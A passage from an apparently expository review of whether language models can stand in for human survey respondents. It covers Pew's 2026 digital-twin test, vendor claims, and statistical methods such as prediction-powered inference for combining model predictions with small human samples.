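*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 13 countries, but still has to use World Values Survey data from 2017 to 2022, the latest wave. Pew's data in GlobalOpinionQA go back as far as 2002. One question asks whether the economic problems of countries like Greece and Italy threaten the respondent's own economy. The right answer depends heavily on the year, but Durmus and colleagues did not include the year in their prompts.

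As with OpinionQA, models may also have memorized the answers, because Anthropic has offered GlobalOpinionQA as a free download since 2023. Memorized totals would most improve results for countries whose polls get more coverage in English, which could widen the measured gap between countries whose opinions models reproduce well and those they reproduce badly. Memorized answers could help both direct prompting and Wu and colleagues' method, so they don't obviously explain the difference between the two in that comparison.

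## Pew Research Center's 2026 test of simulated panelists

OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA rely on polls that are several years old, so models may have memorized the results. In 2026, Pew Research Center, which ran most of those polls, tested models on three surveys of its American Trends Panel that it had only just finished. Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that digital twins of the panelists missed the real answers by an average of 12 percentage points over nearly 300 questions. The error was more than 15 points on about 28 percent of the questions.

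### Building a twin for each panelist

Pew Research Center simulated panelists who had answered both the 2026 survey and a long questionnaire on political attitudes in 2025.

| Survey | Panelists simulated | Model |
|---|---|---|
| January 20–25, 2026 | 6,700 | Claude Opus 4.6 and, for comparison, GPT-5.1 |
| March 23–30, 2026 | 3,398 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| April 20–26, 2026 | 4,981 | Claude Opus 4.6 |

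In all, 8,512 people had answered the January survey, but Opus 4.6 was expensive to run, so the team drew a subsample. Each twin's prompt contained the following:

1. **A standard profile.** This gave the panelist's age, education, race, gender, party and ideology, along with details such as income, county, religious attendance, and whether and how the person voted in 2022 and 2024.
2. **An extended profile.** This added 71 variables from the 2025 questionnaire. Some were general, such as whether most people can be trusted. Others were about particular issues, such as transgender athletes or cuts to Social Security for future retirees.
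3. **An "expert reflection".** GPT-5.1, told to act as a social scientist, wrote a set of observations about the panelist based on the profile. One of them infers that a young graduate who is online "almost constantly" probably sees a wide range of news sources.
4. **The survey so far.** The model answered one question at a time, and the program added each answer to the prompt before asking the next.

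The team gave each twin the questions and answer options in the same order as its human counterpart, and in Spanish if that person had taken the survey in Spanish. The team then weighted the twins' answers as it would weight a real survey.

This is much more information than most of the earlier prompts contained, but the reflection is GPT-5.1's guess at what the profile implies and adds no new information about the panelist. The Opus twins received it too, so their answers partly depend on another company's model. Suchecki and Florès had found that closed models already follow a profile too closely, and the reflection could make that worse.

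Keeping the twin's answers in the prompt could have a similar effect. The team did this to make each twin consistent, but real people often hold views that do not fit together. After a twin has approved of the president, the model may give a high probability to any answer that matches, including approval of everything he does. Asking some of the questions in a fresh prompt would show how much this matters.

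### How Pew measures the error

The report uses a survey average and, for single questions, what Pew Research Center's *Different models get different questions correct* calls the "question-level average absolute error". Read literally, that is the average gap between the twins' percentages and the real ones over all the answers to a question:

error = (1/K) Σᵢ |sᵢ − hᵢ|

Here K is the number of answer options, sᵢ is the percentage of twins who chose answer i, and hᵢ is the percentage of people who did. The survey's error is the average error across its questions.

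Total variation distance is K/2 times this error, where K is the number of possible answers. An error of 12 points therefore corresponds to a distance of 0.12 on a question with two answers and 0.24 on one with four, so Pew's 12 points cannot be compared directly with the distances in the earlier experiments.

Abortion is a good example because Pew Research Center gives the full split for both models. The last two columns and the uniform guess are calculated from those figures.

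| | Legal in all cases | Legal in most | Illegal in most | Illegal in all | Average error | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 23% | 37% | 28% | 11% | – | – |
| Opus 4.6 twins | 13% | 49% | 37% | 0% | 10.5 points | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 twins | 16% | 32% | 49% | 4% | 10.0 points | 0.20 |
| Uniform guess | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 7.8 points | 0.16 |

GPT-5.1 has a slightly smaller average error than Opus on the abortion question, although Opus came closer to the share of Americans who want abortion to be legal in all or most cases. The actual share is 60 percent, and Opus estimated 62 percent while GPT-5.1 estimated 48. A campaign that relied on GPT-5.1 would be wrong about which side has the majority. The average error misses this because it ignores the order of the answers. The uniform guess has a smaller error than either model, mostly because both models underestimated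 how many people hold the strongest views.

Sampling error explains very little of the 12 points. In a simple random sample of 5,000 people, each percentage would typically be off by about half a point. Each twin is also based on someone who answered the survey, so the two samples match on age, party and everything else in the profile.

### Trump's approval rating

In Pew's surveys, 37 percent of adults approved of Donald Trump in January and 34 percent did in April. Among the twins, the figure was 46 percent both times.

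Nearly all of this error came from Republicans. Each party in the table, as in the report's other party figures, includes people who lean toward it. The last column shows the result of Pew's previous human poll on the question as a simple baseline.

| Who approves of Trump | Real | Twins | Previous human poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, January | 37% | 46% | 40% |
| Everyone, April | 34% | 46% | 37% |
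| Republicans, January | 72% | 88% | 78% |
| Republicans, April | 69% | 88% | 72% |
| Democrats, January | 6% | 7% | 6% |
| Democrats, April | 5% | 8% | 6% |

The twins missed the national figure by 9 points and then by 12, while copying the previous poll would have missed it by 3 points each time. The twins' estimate also did not move between January and April, so a pollster relying on it would have wrongly concluded that Trump was not losing support.

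The profile probably explains part of the failure. It recorded how panelists voted in 2024 and what they thought in 2025, so a person who had voted for Trump but had since stopped approving of him still had a Trump supporter's profile. In January, 84 percent of his 2024 voters approved of him. Opus estimated 99 percent and GPT-5.1 estimated 97 percent. Both models seem to have treated a vote for Trump as a sign of lasting approval.

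### Larger errors within groups

*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith et al., 2026) reports average errors of 16.1 points for Republicans, 13.6 for Democrats and 15.1 for Black adults. The error for each party was larger than for the public as a whole because opposite errors partly cancel when the groups are combined. For example, the share saying the United States was doing enough to prevent civilian casualties in its conflict with Iran was 29 points too high among twins of Republicans and 9 points too low among twins of Democrats, but the national figure was off by only 10 points.

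On most questions in the next table, the gap between the parties is also too large among the twins. The gaps are calculated from Pew's percentages for each party.

| Question | Democrats, real | Democrats, twins | Republicans, real | Republicans, twins | Gap, real | Gap, twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of the strikes on Iran | 9% | 9% | 67% | 93% | 58 | 84 |
| US is doing enough to prevent civilian casualties | 19% | 10% | 65% | 94% | 46 | 84 |
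| The conflict will leave Iranians worse off | 56% | 94% | 17% | 13% | 39 | 81 |
| Acceptable to film immigration officers | 88% | 99% | 60% | 72% | 28 | 27 |
| Acceptable for immigration officers to cover their faces | 11% | 1% | 67% | 35% | 56 | 34 |

On the question about Iranians being worse off, the twins' gap between the parties was twice the real one. On face coverings, their gap was much too small, because Opus estimated that only about a third of Republicans would accept masked officers when two thirds did. Shrinking every party difference by the same factor would not fix these estimates, because it would make the face-coverings estimate worse.

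### Answers that no twin chose

Pew had hoped that simulating individuals would preserve variety, since two twins with similar profiles could answer differently, but they seldom did. When Pew asked which country gains more from trade between the United States and China, 98 percent of the twins answered China, 56 points above the real share. Among real panelists, 24 percent thought both countries gain equally, 19 percent were not sure, and 10 percent thought the United States gains more.

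Pew Research Center also counted how many questions had an answer that hardly anyone picked:

| Least popular answer on the question | Human surveys | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by nobody | 0% of questions | 47% of questions |
| Chosen by fewer than 1 in 100 | 1% | 66% |
| Chosen by fewer than 1 in 20 | 27% | 77% |

The answers that no twin gave were often the strongest ones. For example, no twin described Trump as "very" honest, though at least a tenth of Americans did.

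The problem also affects subjects other than politics. On a question about trouble falling asleep, 77 percent of the twins answered "some days", compared with 36 percent of people. Party, religion and income are poor predictors of how a person sleeps, so Opus gave almost everyone an answer near the middle. Similarly, 13 percent of Americans have visited ten or more foreign countries, compared with 1 percent of the twins.

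Pew published full answer splits for several of these questions, so it is possible to check whether the twins did better than a uniform guess. These are average errors in percentage points, calculated with the formula above:

| Question | Twins | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of sleep | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| Trump is a good role model | 10.8 | 14.3 |
| Trouble falling asleep | 16.4 | 11.8 |
| Trump stands up for what he believes in | 17.5 | 7.5 |
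| Trump keeps his promises | 24.3 | 7.8 |
| A question on data centers, answered "a lot", "a little" or "nothing at all" | 30.0 | 10.4 |

The uniform guess is more accurate than the twins on four of the six questions, as it was on abortion. Pew chose these questions to illustrate the twins' failures, so the result is weak evidence about the other 290 or so. But it shows that a simulation with a hundred facts about each person can do worse on a question than a guess that uses no information. The report would be more useful if it included a uniform guess for every question.

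### Two models and two different publics

On the January survey, Opus's average error was 11.4 points and GPT-5.1's was 13.3. Pew found that, despite these similar averages, the models did well on almost entirely different questions and produced different descriptions of the country.

| January 2026 | Real | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69% | 70% | 100% |
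| Their side has been losing more often than winning | 63% | 63% | 100% |
| There are clear solutions to most big issues | 56% | 25% | 57% |
| Trump voters who approve of him very strongly | 65% | 46% | 88% |
| Trump voters who approve of him less strongly | 19% | 53% | 9% |

GPT-5.1 tended to choose the ends of a scale and Opus the middle. For instance, 68 percent of people were concerned about gasoline prices, about half of them very concerned. Nearly all of both models' twins were concerned, but most of GPT-5.1's were "very" concerned and most of Opus's were "somewhat" concerned.

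The choice of model could reverse a poll's finding about Republicans, even with the same questionnaire, profiles and instructions. In the human survey, 74 percent of Republicans had a favorable view of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. Among their simulated twins, 85 percent of Opus's had a favorable view, while 63 percent of GPT-5.1's had an unfavorable one.

Averaging the two models' estimates can reduce their errors on strength of feeling, because they err in opposite directions. For strong approval among Trump voters, the average is 67 percent, only 2 points from the true figure. Averaging does not remove errors that the models share, however, and both greatly overestimated how many Trump voters approved of him overall.

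Pollsters also cannot easily know in advance which model to trust. Pew lists 23 questions from the January survey on which at least one model came within 5 points. They cover topics such as retirement accounts, housing costs, tariffs and police searches, with no obvious subject in common. A pollster needs the human answers to find out which questions a model gets right.

### What the richer prompts bought

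The steering gain cannot be calculated from Pew's tests, because every configuration Pew tried on the January survey included the standard profile. To measure the gain, Pew would also have had to ask Opus the same questions without describing a panelist. At least one other study, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), has this control. It includes twins with only demographics and twins with an empty persona.

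The published errors also come from twins with both the extended profile and the expert reflection, with the model set to low reasoning. These errors alone do not show how much of the accuracy comes from the 71 earlier answers or the reflection, or whether more reasoning would help.

The January score may be slightly too favorable, because developers who choose their settings on one survey tend to score better on that survey than on the next. Opus's error was 11.4 points in January and 12 across all three surveys. The difference is small, and the January questions may have been easier.

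Verasight, which sells human surveys and ran the June 2025 test of silicon sampling, has varied its prompts over several experiments, but its public summaries give fewer details than Pew's report. In the first experiment, Verasight weighted the human and simulated samples the same way. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* summarizes earlier results, in which the simulated totals were within 4 points on familiar political questions, but subgroup errors averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest subgroups.

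The firm then tried to improve on this by switching to GPT-5, having the model reason before answering, and adding each person's voting record and an "attitudinal anchor", presumably an opinion the person had already given. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* concludes that these changes did not reliably improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. One estimate of attitudes to immigration was off by 11.3 points. A third experiment, on brand awareness and product testing, went much worse than the political ones. Consumer opinions of a particular product probably appear much less often in training text than opinions of a president.

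Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that a later system, THESEUS, came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and within 1.8 points on the congressional vote, the two most familiar questions. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Using newer models, combining models and adding live news did not help, and some of these changes made the answers worse.

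Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. This is what one would expect if most of the error comes from the model. Independent errors combine as

total error = √(model error² + sampling error²)

On an evenly divided question, the sampling error is about 2.2 points with 500 people and 0.7 with 5,000. If the model's own error is 6.7 points, the larger sample reduces the total error from about 7.1 points to 6.7, and adding more people cannot bring it below that.

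THESEUS's errors by party were similar in size to Pew's but differed in direction. Its error was 6.6 points overall, 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. Verasight says the model pulled every group toward an even split, whereas Pew's twins usually exaggerated the gap between the parties. The two firms built their prompts differently, so simulated surveys may not share a single bias that a standard correction could remove.

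These experiments suggest that adding information to the prompt helps little beyond a certain point, but they do not establish where that point is. Park and colleagues did get better predictions by adding interviews and survey answers, but those answers covered the same subjects as the questions they were used to predict. Many of Pew's questions, by contrast, were about events that happened after the panelists filled in the 2025 questionnaire.

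### Objections to the test

Pew acknowledges that asking a model directly for a group's percentages usually gives more accurate totals than simulating twins. It chose twins because it wanted to see where a simulation fails and because they let researchers break down the results by any characteristic. The 12-point figure therefore probably understates how accurately Opus 4.6 can estimate national percentages.

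Grief-Albert and colleagues provide some evidence of how pessimistic Pew's result is. They asked the same model, Opus, for percentages on questions about the economy, and its total variation distance from the poll results was 0.142. With four answers per question, that is about 7 points on Pew's measure. However, the questions came from a 2019 poll whose results Opus may have learned in training, so this figure is not directly comparable to Pew's.

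Some of the events were also almost certainly too recent to be in Opus's training data, including the conflict with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. On questions about the conflict, Opus's estimates were 10 to 19 points higher than the real figures.

But recent events cannot explain most of the error. Pew had asked more than 120 of the questions before, and it found that the average error on these was also 12 points, regardless of how much opinion had changed over the years. Opus was also wrong about how people sleep, which had nothing to do with the news. Adding news articles to the prompt did not help in Verasight's experiment. A model given news of the strikes on Iran would still have to predict how Republicans reacted to them, and about a third of Republicans did not react as their party label would suggest.

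Pew acknowledges that newer models may do better. Anthropic and OpenAI have both replaced the models in the test, but nobody has published a rerun of the three surveys on the replacements. The earlier results for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are not encouraging, since both still tied people's opinions too closely to their politics.

Pew is not a neutral judge either, since its own policy gives it some reason to welcome a poor result for simulated respondents. Two days before the report came out, Deane (2026) wrote in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that real people answer Pew's surveys and that Pew does not use AI to create or model public opinion. But Pew described its pipeline in detail and spent a good deal of money giving the twins a rich prompt, which suggests it did not design the test to make them fail.

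### What the sellers claim

Companies that sell simulated respondents publish much better figures. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study* (2026) advertises a result within 0.7 points of both candidates' shares of the 2024 popular vote. It also lists Pew, Gallup and the Census among the sources used to check the company's twins across 19 subjects.

The vote figure is weak evidence because the 2024 result had been public for more than a year. A model's training data could have included it, and a company could have adjusted its method until the total matched. Two-candidate votes are also unusually easy to match, as Sun and colleagues' made-up respondents showed. Verasight's system and its first experiment also produced accurate totals on familiar questions but large errors elsewhere.

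YouGov, which runs a large panel of real people and also sells digital twins of them, attributes the advantage of its twins to a "continuously updated" understanding of real people in *Why YouGov's approach to digital twins is fundamentally different – and better* (2026). This addresses a weakness in Pew's test. If the profiles of Trump voters had included what they thought of him last month, Opus would have been much less likely to make 99 percent of them approve.

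That remedy requires a company to keep surveying the people it simulates. It also narrows the twins' use, because a firm that asked its panel about Trump last month already has a good estimate of his approval this month. The twins would have to predict answers to questions the panel has not been asked, and do so more accurately than a pollster who reused the panel's answers to the most similar question. A company could show this by publishing its twins' predictions before a human poll begins, as Bafna and colleagues did in Baltimore, and then reporting the error for every question and every group.

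## Combining prompted predictions with a small human survey

A pollster can use simulated respondents to make her survey smaller without replacing it. She has the model predict an answer for everyone in a large population, interviews a random sample of those people, and uses the interviews to estimate the error in the predictions and correct for it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) showed in *Prediction-Powered Inference* that this works with predictions from any machine-learning system, whatever its flaws. The model can be closed, because the pollster needs only its answers. As Wei and Zhu (2026) point out in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, survey statisticians have long made the same correction to averages and call it the difference estimator.

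### Subtracting the average error

Suppose a researcher wants to know what percentage of adults in a city support a new rail line. The model predicts an answer from each adult's profile, and the predictions average 60 percent support. She then interviews 200 adults chosen at random. The predictions for these 200 adults average 61 percent support, but only 49 percent of the adults support the line. The predictions for this sample were 12 points too high, so her corrected estimate for the city is 60 − 12 = 48 percent.

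In symbols, the estimate is

(1/N) Σⱼ f(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

The first sum covers the N people in the population, and f(xⱼ) is the model's prediction from person j's profile. The second covers the n people she interviewed, and yᵢ is person i's real answer, 1 for support and 0 for opposition. For a question with several answers, she can separately estimate the share who choose each one.

Reordered, the calculation is 49 + (60 − 61) = 48, where 49 is the percentage from her interviews alone. The model's only contribution is to lower this by a point, because its predictions indicate that her sample happened to include slightly too many people with the profile of a supporter. If the model had overstated everyone's support by another 20 points, the 60 and the 61 would both have risen by 20 and the estimate would still be 48.

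The correction assumes that the people interviewed are a random sample of the population for which the model made predictions. Real samples need weights, and Wei and Zhu give a weighted version of the formula. They also warn that the method does not correct the bias that arises when certain kinds of people refuse to answer the survey.

### What determines the saving

If the people interviewed are not among the N, the variance of the estimate is

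Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

compared with Var(y)/n for the interviews alone. When N is very large, the first term almost disappears. The model then helps only if its errors, y − f, vary less from person to person than the answers themselves do.

They often vary more. For this reason, researchers usually multiply every prediction by a weight λ between 0, which ignores the model, and 1, which gives the formula above. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as the human answers alone. With a very large N, the best weight is Cov(y, f)/Var(f), and the variance becomes

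(1 − r²) × Var(y)/n

where r is the correlation between people's predicted and real answers. The result is as precise as a survey of n/(1 − r²) people, which is called the effective sample size. To reach a given precision, the pollster needs a share r² fewer interviews.

These three invented models each predict 60 percent support for the rail line when the true figure is 48 percent, so each is off by 12 points.

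| Individual answers predicted correctly | 200 interviews are worth, at full weight | Best weight | 200 interviews are worth, at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 269 | 0.63 | 326 |
| 60% | 129 | 0.22 | 209 |
| 50% (predictions unrelated to answers) | 102 | 0 | 200 |

Giving the second model's predictions full weight makes the survey less precise than using no predictions. When they are weighted optimally, they improve its precision by as much as nine more interviews would.

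Because r is squared, weak correlations save few interviews. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25 interviews in 100, 0.3 saves 9, and 0.1 saves 1. In the European Social Survey test by Suchecki and Florès, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correlated at 0.28 with real people's answers, which would save about 8 interviews in 100. Even the best possible prediction from those profiles would save only 19. The profiles also included people's personal values, which pollsters seldom know about people they have not interviewed.

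### Food, living standards and the Supreme Court

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested the correction on three questions. The first, from a national health survey, asked roughly 8,500 people what they had eaten in the past 24 hours, with the aim of estimating their average calorie intake. The other two came from Pew's panel. One asked 691 people to compare their standard of living with their parents' at the same age, and the other asked 643 people how well Supreme Court justices keep their politics out of major cases.

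They used three small open models and one closed model, GPT-4o mini, in four ways:

- The *demographic prompt* listed the person's attributes, 12 for the food survey and 25 for Pew's.
- The *persona prompt* added a description of the person that another language model had written from the person's earlier answers.
- Two *fine-tuned* versions had extra training, one on earlier rounds of the same survey and the other on the Pew questions that Suh and colleagues had collected.

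They then corrected each set of predictions with 100 real answers. The table gives the error as a percentage of the true average. The last column expresses the gain in precision as a number of interviews.

| Prompt and question | Error, uncorrected | Error, corrected | 100 interviews are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic, food | 88% | 1.8% | 106 |
| Demographic, living standards | 48% | 6.8% | 105 |
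| Demographic, Supreme Court | 31% | 4.5% | 103 |
| Persona, food | 82% | 4.0% | 114 |
| Persona, living standards | 50% | 4.4% | 106 |
| Persona, Supreme Court | 20% | 7.7% | 101 |

A random sample of 100 people gives an unbiased estimate without any model, so the fall in error is less impressive than it looks. Krsteski and colleagues used the human answers to calculate how much weight to give the predictions. The weights averaged about 0.15 for food, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates come mostly from the interviews. When they gave the predictions full weight instead, every method made every estimate less precise, and 100 interviews gave only as much precision as 27 to 86 would have given without the predictions.

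The percentages for the two Pew questions also depend on how the team numbered the answers. The living-standards scale runs from 1 to 6, and 6 is "not sure", so that answer counts as one step beyond "much worse".

The last column is a better measure of what prompting adds, and it is only weakly related to the uncorrected error. On food, the persona prompt missed the average by 82 percent but added the equivalent of 14 interviews, while the model fine-tuned on the same survey missed by only 7 percent and added the equivalent of 3. A badly wrong average does no harm as long as the model predicts higher values for the people who eat more.

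The gain of 14 required a record of what each person, including those outside the sample of 100, had eaten on an earlier day. A company with a standing panel has such records, but a pollster who draws a new sample does not. The earlier day's intake could also serve as the prediction without a language model. Krsteski and colleagues use it as a baseline for uncorrected error, and it missed by 8 percent, but they do not report in their main results how many interviews it would add after correction.

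The gains shrank as the team increased the number of real answers from 50 to 200. One reason is that only about 550 to 600 other people were left for each Pew question, so noise in the average prediction had a larger effect.

### Where to spend scarce human answers

A pollster cannot use the same interviews both to fine-tune a model and to correct its predictions. The model will predict the people it was trained on unusually well, so their answers would understate its typical error. The same applies to answers included in the prompt as examples.

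To see how to divide them, Krsteski and colleagues took 1,000 answers from the food survey and tried several splits between fine-tuning and correction. The error was lowest when they spent 20 percent on fine-tuning and the rest on correction. Spending more on fine-tuning made the estimates slightly more precise but more biased. They recommend these uses:

| Aim | Advice |
|---|---|
| Smallest error in the total | Most answers to correction, with a fine-tuned model |
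| Fewest interviews | Most answers to correction, with persona prompts |
| No earlier answers and no means to fine-tune | Demographic prompts and correction |
| A model for follow-up questions | All answers to fine-tuning |

The last row differs because the correction changes only the total. It leaves the simulated respondents as wrong as before, so it doesn't help a pollster who wants to question them further. For users of closed models who cannot fine-tune, the advice is to use every new human answer for correction. Krsteski and colleagues call their findings directional because they tested the split on a single question about food.

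### Opinions and health in two national surveys

Wei and Zhu tested many more questions, using 37 measures, mostly of opinions, from the 2022 General Social Survey (GSS) and 46 from the 2017 National Health Interview Survey. For the large population, they used more than three million records from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which include people's age, education, occupation and income but not their opinions.

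The language models included GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt described a person and asked the survey question. The few-shot prompts for the GSS also gave the profiles of 20 people from earlier years and their answers to the same question. The few-shot prompts for the health survey gave 15 examples. Wei and Zhu do not compare prompts with and without examples, so their results do not measure the effect of the examples.

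They compared the language models with conventional statistical models trained on real answers. The table gives the average gain in effective sample size and, in brackets, the number of interviews saved in a survey that would otherwise need 1,000.

| Source of the predictions | GSS | Health survey |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model trained on earlier years | 7.5% (70) | 12.2% (109) |
| Statistical model trained on the same year | 6.5% (61) | 9.8% (89) |
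| Best language model | 2.8% (27) | 2.6% (25) |

For the GSS, which had 3,544 respondents, a gain of 2.8 percent is equivalent to about 99 extra interviews. That is a real saving for a survey with long interviews, but conventional statistics saved more than twice as many. The last row also slightly overstates the gain from language models, because Wei and Zhu picked the model with the largest gain on each survey. But their formula gives predictions full weight, and a tuned weight might have helped the language models.

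Without correction, the language models' averages were sometimes too inaccurate to be useful. The worst missed the survey's average by 0.98 standard deviations in the GSS and by 1.37 in the health survey.

Language models have the advantage on new questions, which have no past answers to train a statistical model on. GPT-5-mini's predictions of how people rate their own health had a correlation of 0.44 with the real answers. A statistical model trained on 100 people reached 0.33, and it needed about 1,000 to reach 0.46. But self-rated health is unusually predictable from age and income, and Wei and Zhu found that many social and political attitudes were not.

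Saving interviews this way also takes many model runs. Suppose a model explains 5 percent of the variance in answers and a pollster interviews 1,000 people. If she adds predictions for another 10,000 people, her survey is about as precise as one with 1,047 interviews. She has to run the model 11,000 times for each question to gain the equivalent of 47 more. That may be worthwhile with a short prompt and a cheap model, but much less so with prompts as long as the ones Pew gave Claude Opus 4.6.

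### Corrections within a group

A correction based on the whole sample can make the estimate for a group worse. On Pew's question about civilian casualties in Iran, the twins' estimates were 10 points too high overall, 29 too high for Republicans and 9 too low for Democrats. Subtracting 10 points from every estimate would correct the national figure but leave the estimate for Republicans 19 points too high and the one for Democrats 19 points too low.

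Krsteski and colleagues saw a milder case of this in the food survey. They applied one correction to everyone and checked the error in seven groups. It fell in six, for example from 7.8 to 4.8 percent for Mexican Americans, but rose from 4.6 to 7.3 percent for women.

The remedy is to measure the error within each group, which requires interviewing its members. If a group makes up an eighth of the public, a survey of 200 people will include about 25 of them. On an evenly divided question, the standard error for the group is then 10 percentage points. Combining the survey with model predictions that correlate at 0.3 with the members' answers lowers it only to 9.5. Wei and Zhu warn that corrections based on so few people can be unstable, and that good predictions overall can hide poor ones for a small group.

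They did not measure gains for separate groups. Their closest test was of differences between groups, such as between men and women of the same age, education and race. On this test, the best language model's gains were between 1.3 and 3.3 percent in the GSS and below 1 percent in the health survey.

If the prompt says only "Answer as a Republican" and the pollster asks for percentages, every Republican gets the same prediction. A constant prediction doesn't correlate with Republicans' actual answers, so it cannot reduce the number of Republicans she has to interview, even if the percentages are nearly right. Flattening has a similar effect. When 98 percent of Pew's twins gave the same answer about trade with China, their answers contained almost no information about which panelists would answer differently.

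Predictions based on party can greatly reduce the number of interviews needed to estimate a national figure. In the invented example of gun laws, party explained 64 percent of the variance, so the predictions would save 64 interviews in 100. But many pollsters already get most of this saving without a model by weighting their samples to match the known mix of parties.

### How many respondents a model is worth

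*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) proposes a measure that credits a model for correctly predicting a group's total, which prediction-powered inference does not do. The measure requires no interviews on the new question, but it needs similar old questions with answers from people.

Suppose 40 percent of people support a policy, but 60 percent of simulated respondents do. With 10 simulated answers, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about 30 points, so the interval around 60 percent includes the true value. With 1,000 answers, the margin is 3 points and the interval excludes it. The interval begins to exclude 40 percent after about 23 answers, and further answers only narrow it around the wrong value.

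Huang and colleagues find this limit for a whole set of questions:

1. Have the model answer each old question many times, using randomly drawn profiles.
2. For each number k, calculate an interval from the first k simulated answers to each question, and count how often it misses the real survey's result.
3. Choose the largest k for which the intervals miss on no more than 2.5 percent of questions, provided that every smaller k passes too.
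4. For a new question of the same kind, generate k answers and report the interval.

The limit in step 3 is 2.5 percent, half the 5 percent that a 95 percent interval allows, because the real survey is also a sample and its sampling error can hide about half the misses. Huang and colleagues also widen the intervals by a factor of √C and divide k by C to get the number of human respondents the model is equivalent to.

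They compare the model to a call centre with a fixed staff of real people chosen at random. Each request goes to one of them, so more requests reveal more about the staff but nothing more about the country. This fits Verasight's finding that simulating 5,000 people was hardly more accurate than simulating 500.

A model's large errors determine how many survey respondents it can match, because the intervals have to contain the true percentage for nearly all questions. If a model predicts 60 percent and is within 12 points of the true figure on 95 percent of questions, it is about as accurate as a survey of 64 people. To match a survey of 1,000, it would have to stay within about 3 points.

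Huang and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on 385 OpinionQA questions and a set of school mathematics questions. They used three fifths of the questions to choose k and the rest to check it. The intervals missed about as often as intended or less. The number of people a model was equivalent to varied considerably across models and the two subjects. They proved that k corresponds to a number of people only for questions with two answers. The OpinionQA questions have five answers, which they converted to an average score, so the numbers for that dataset are more approximate.

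A rougher calculation puts the earlier results in the same terms. Pew's twins were off by 12 points on the typical question. A random sample of about 11 people would have the same average error on evenly divided yes-or-no questions, so the twins were at most as accurate as a random sample of about 11 respondents. The percentages that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for questions about the economy, which had four possible answers, were off by about 7 points. A random sample of about 24 people has the same average error when the four answers are equally popular, so those percentages were at most as accurate as a random sample of about 24 respondents.

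A pollster could average such an estimate with her own survey, counting the model as 11 or 24 extra people. This would help noticeably if she had interviewed only 30 members of a small group, but hardly at all if she had interviewed 1,000. Unlike the correction, the average can be biased on any particular question. It also relies on the new question resembling the old ones, which is doubtful when it concerns an event that has just happened.
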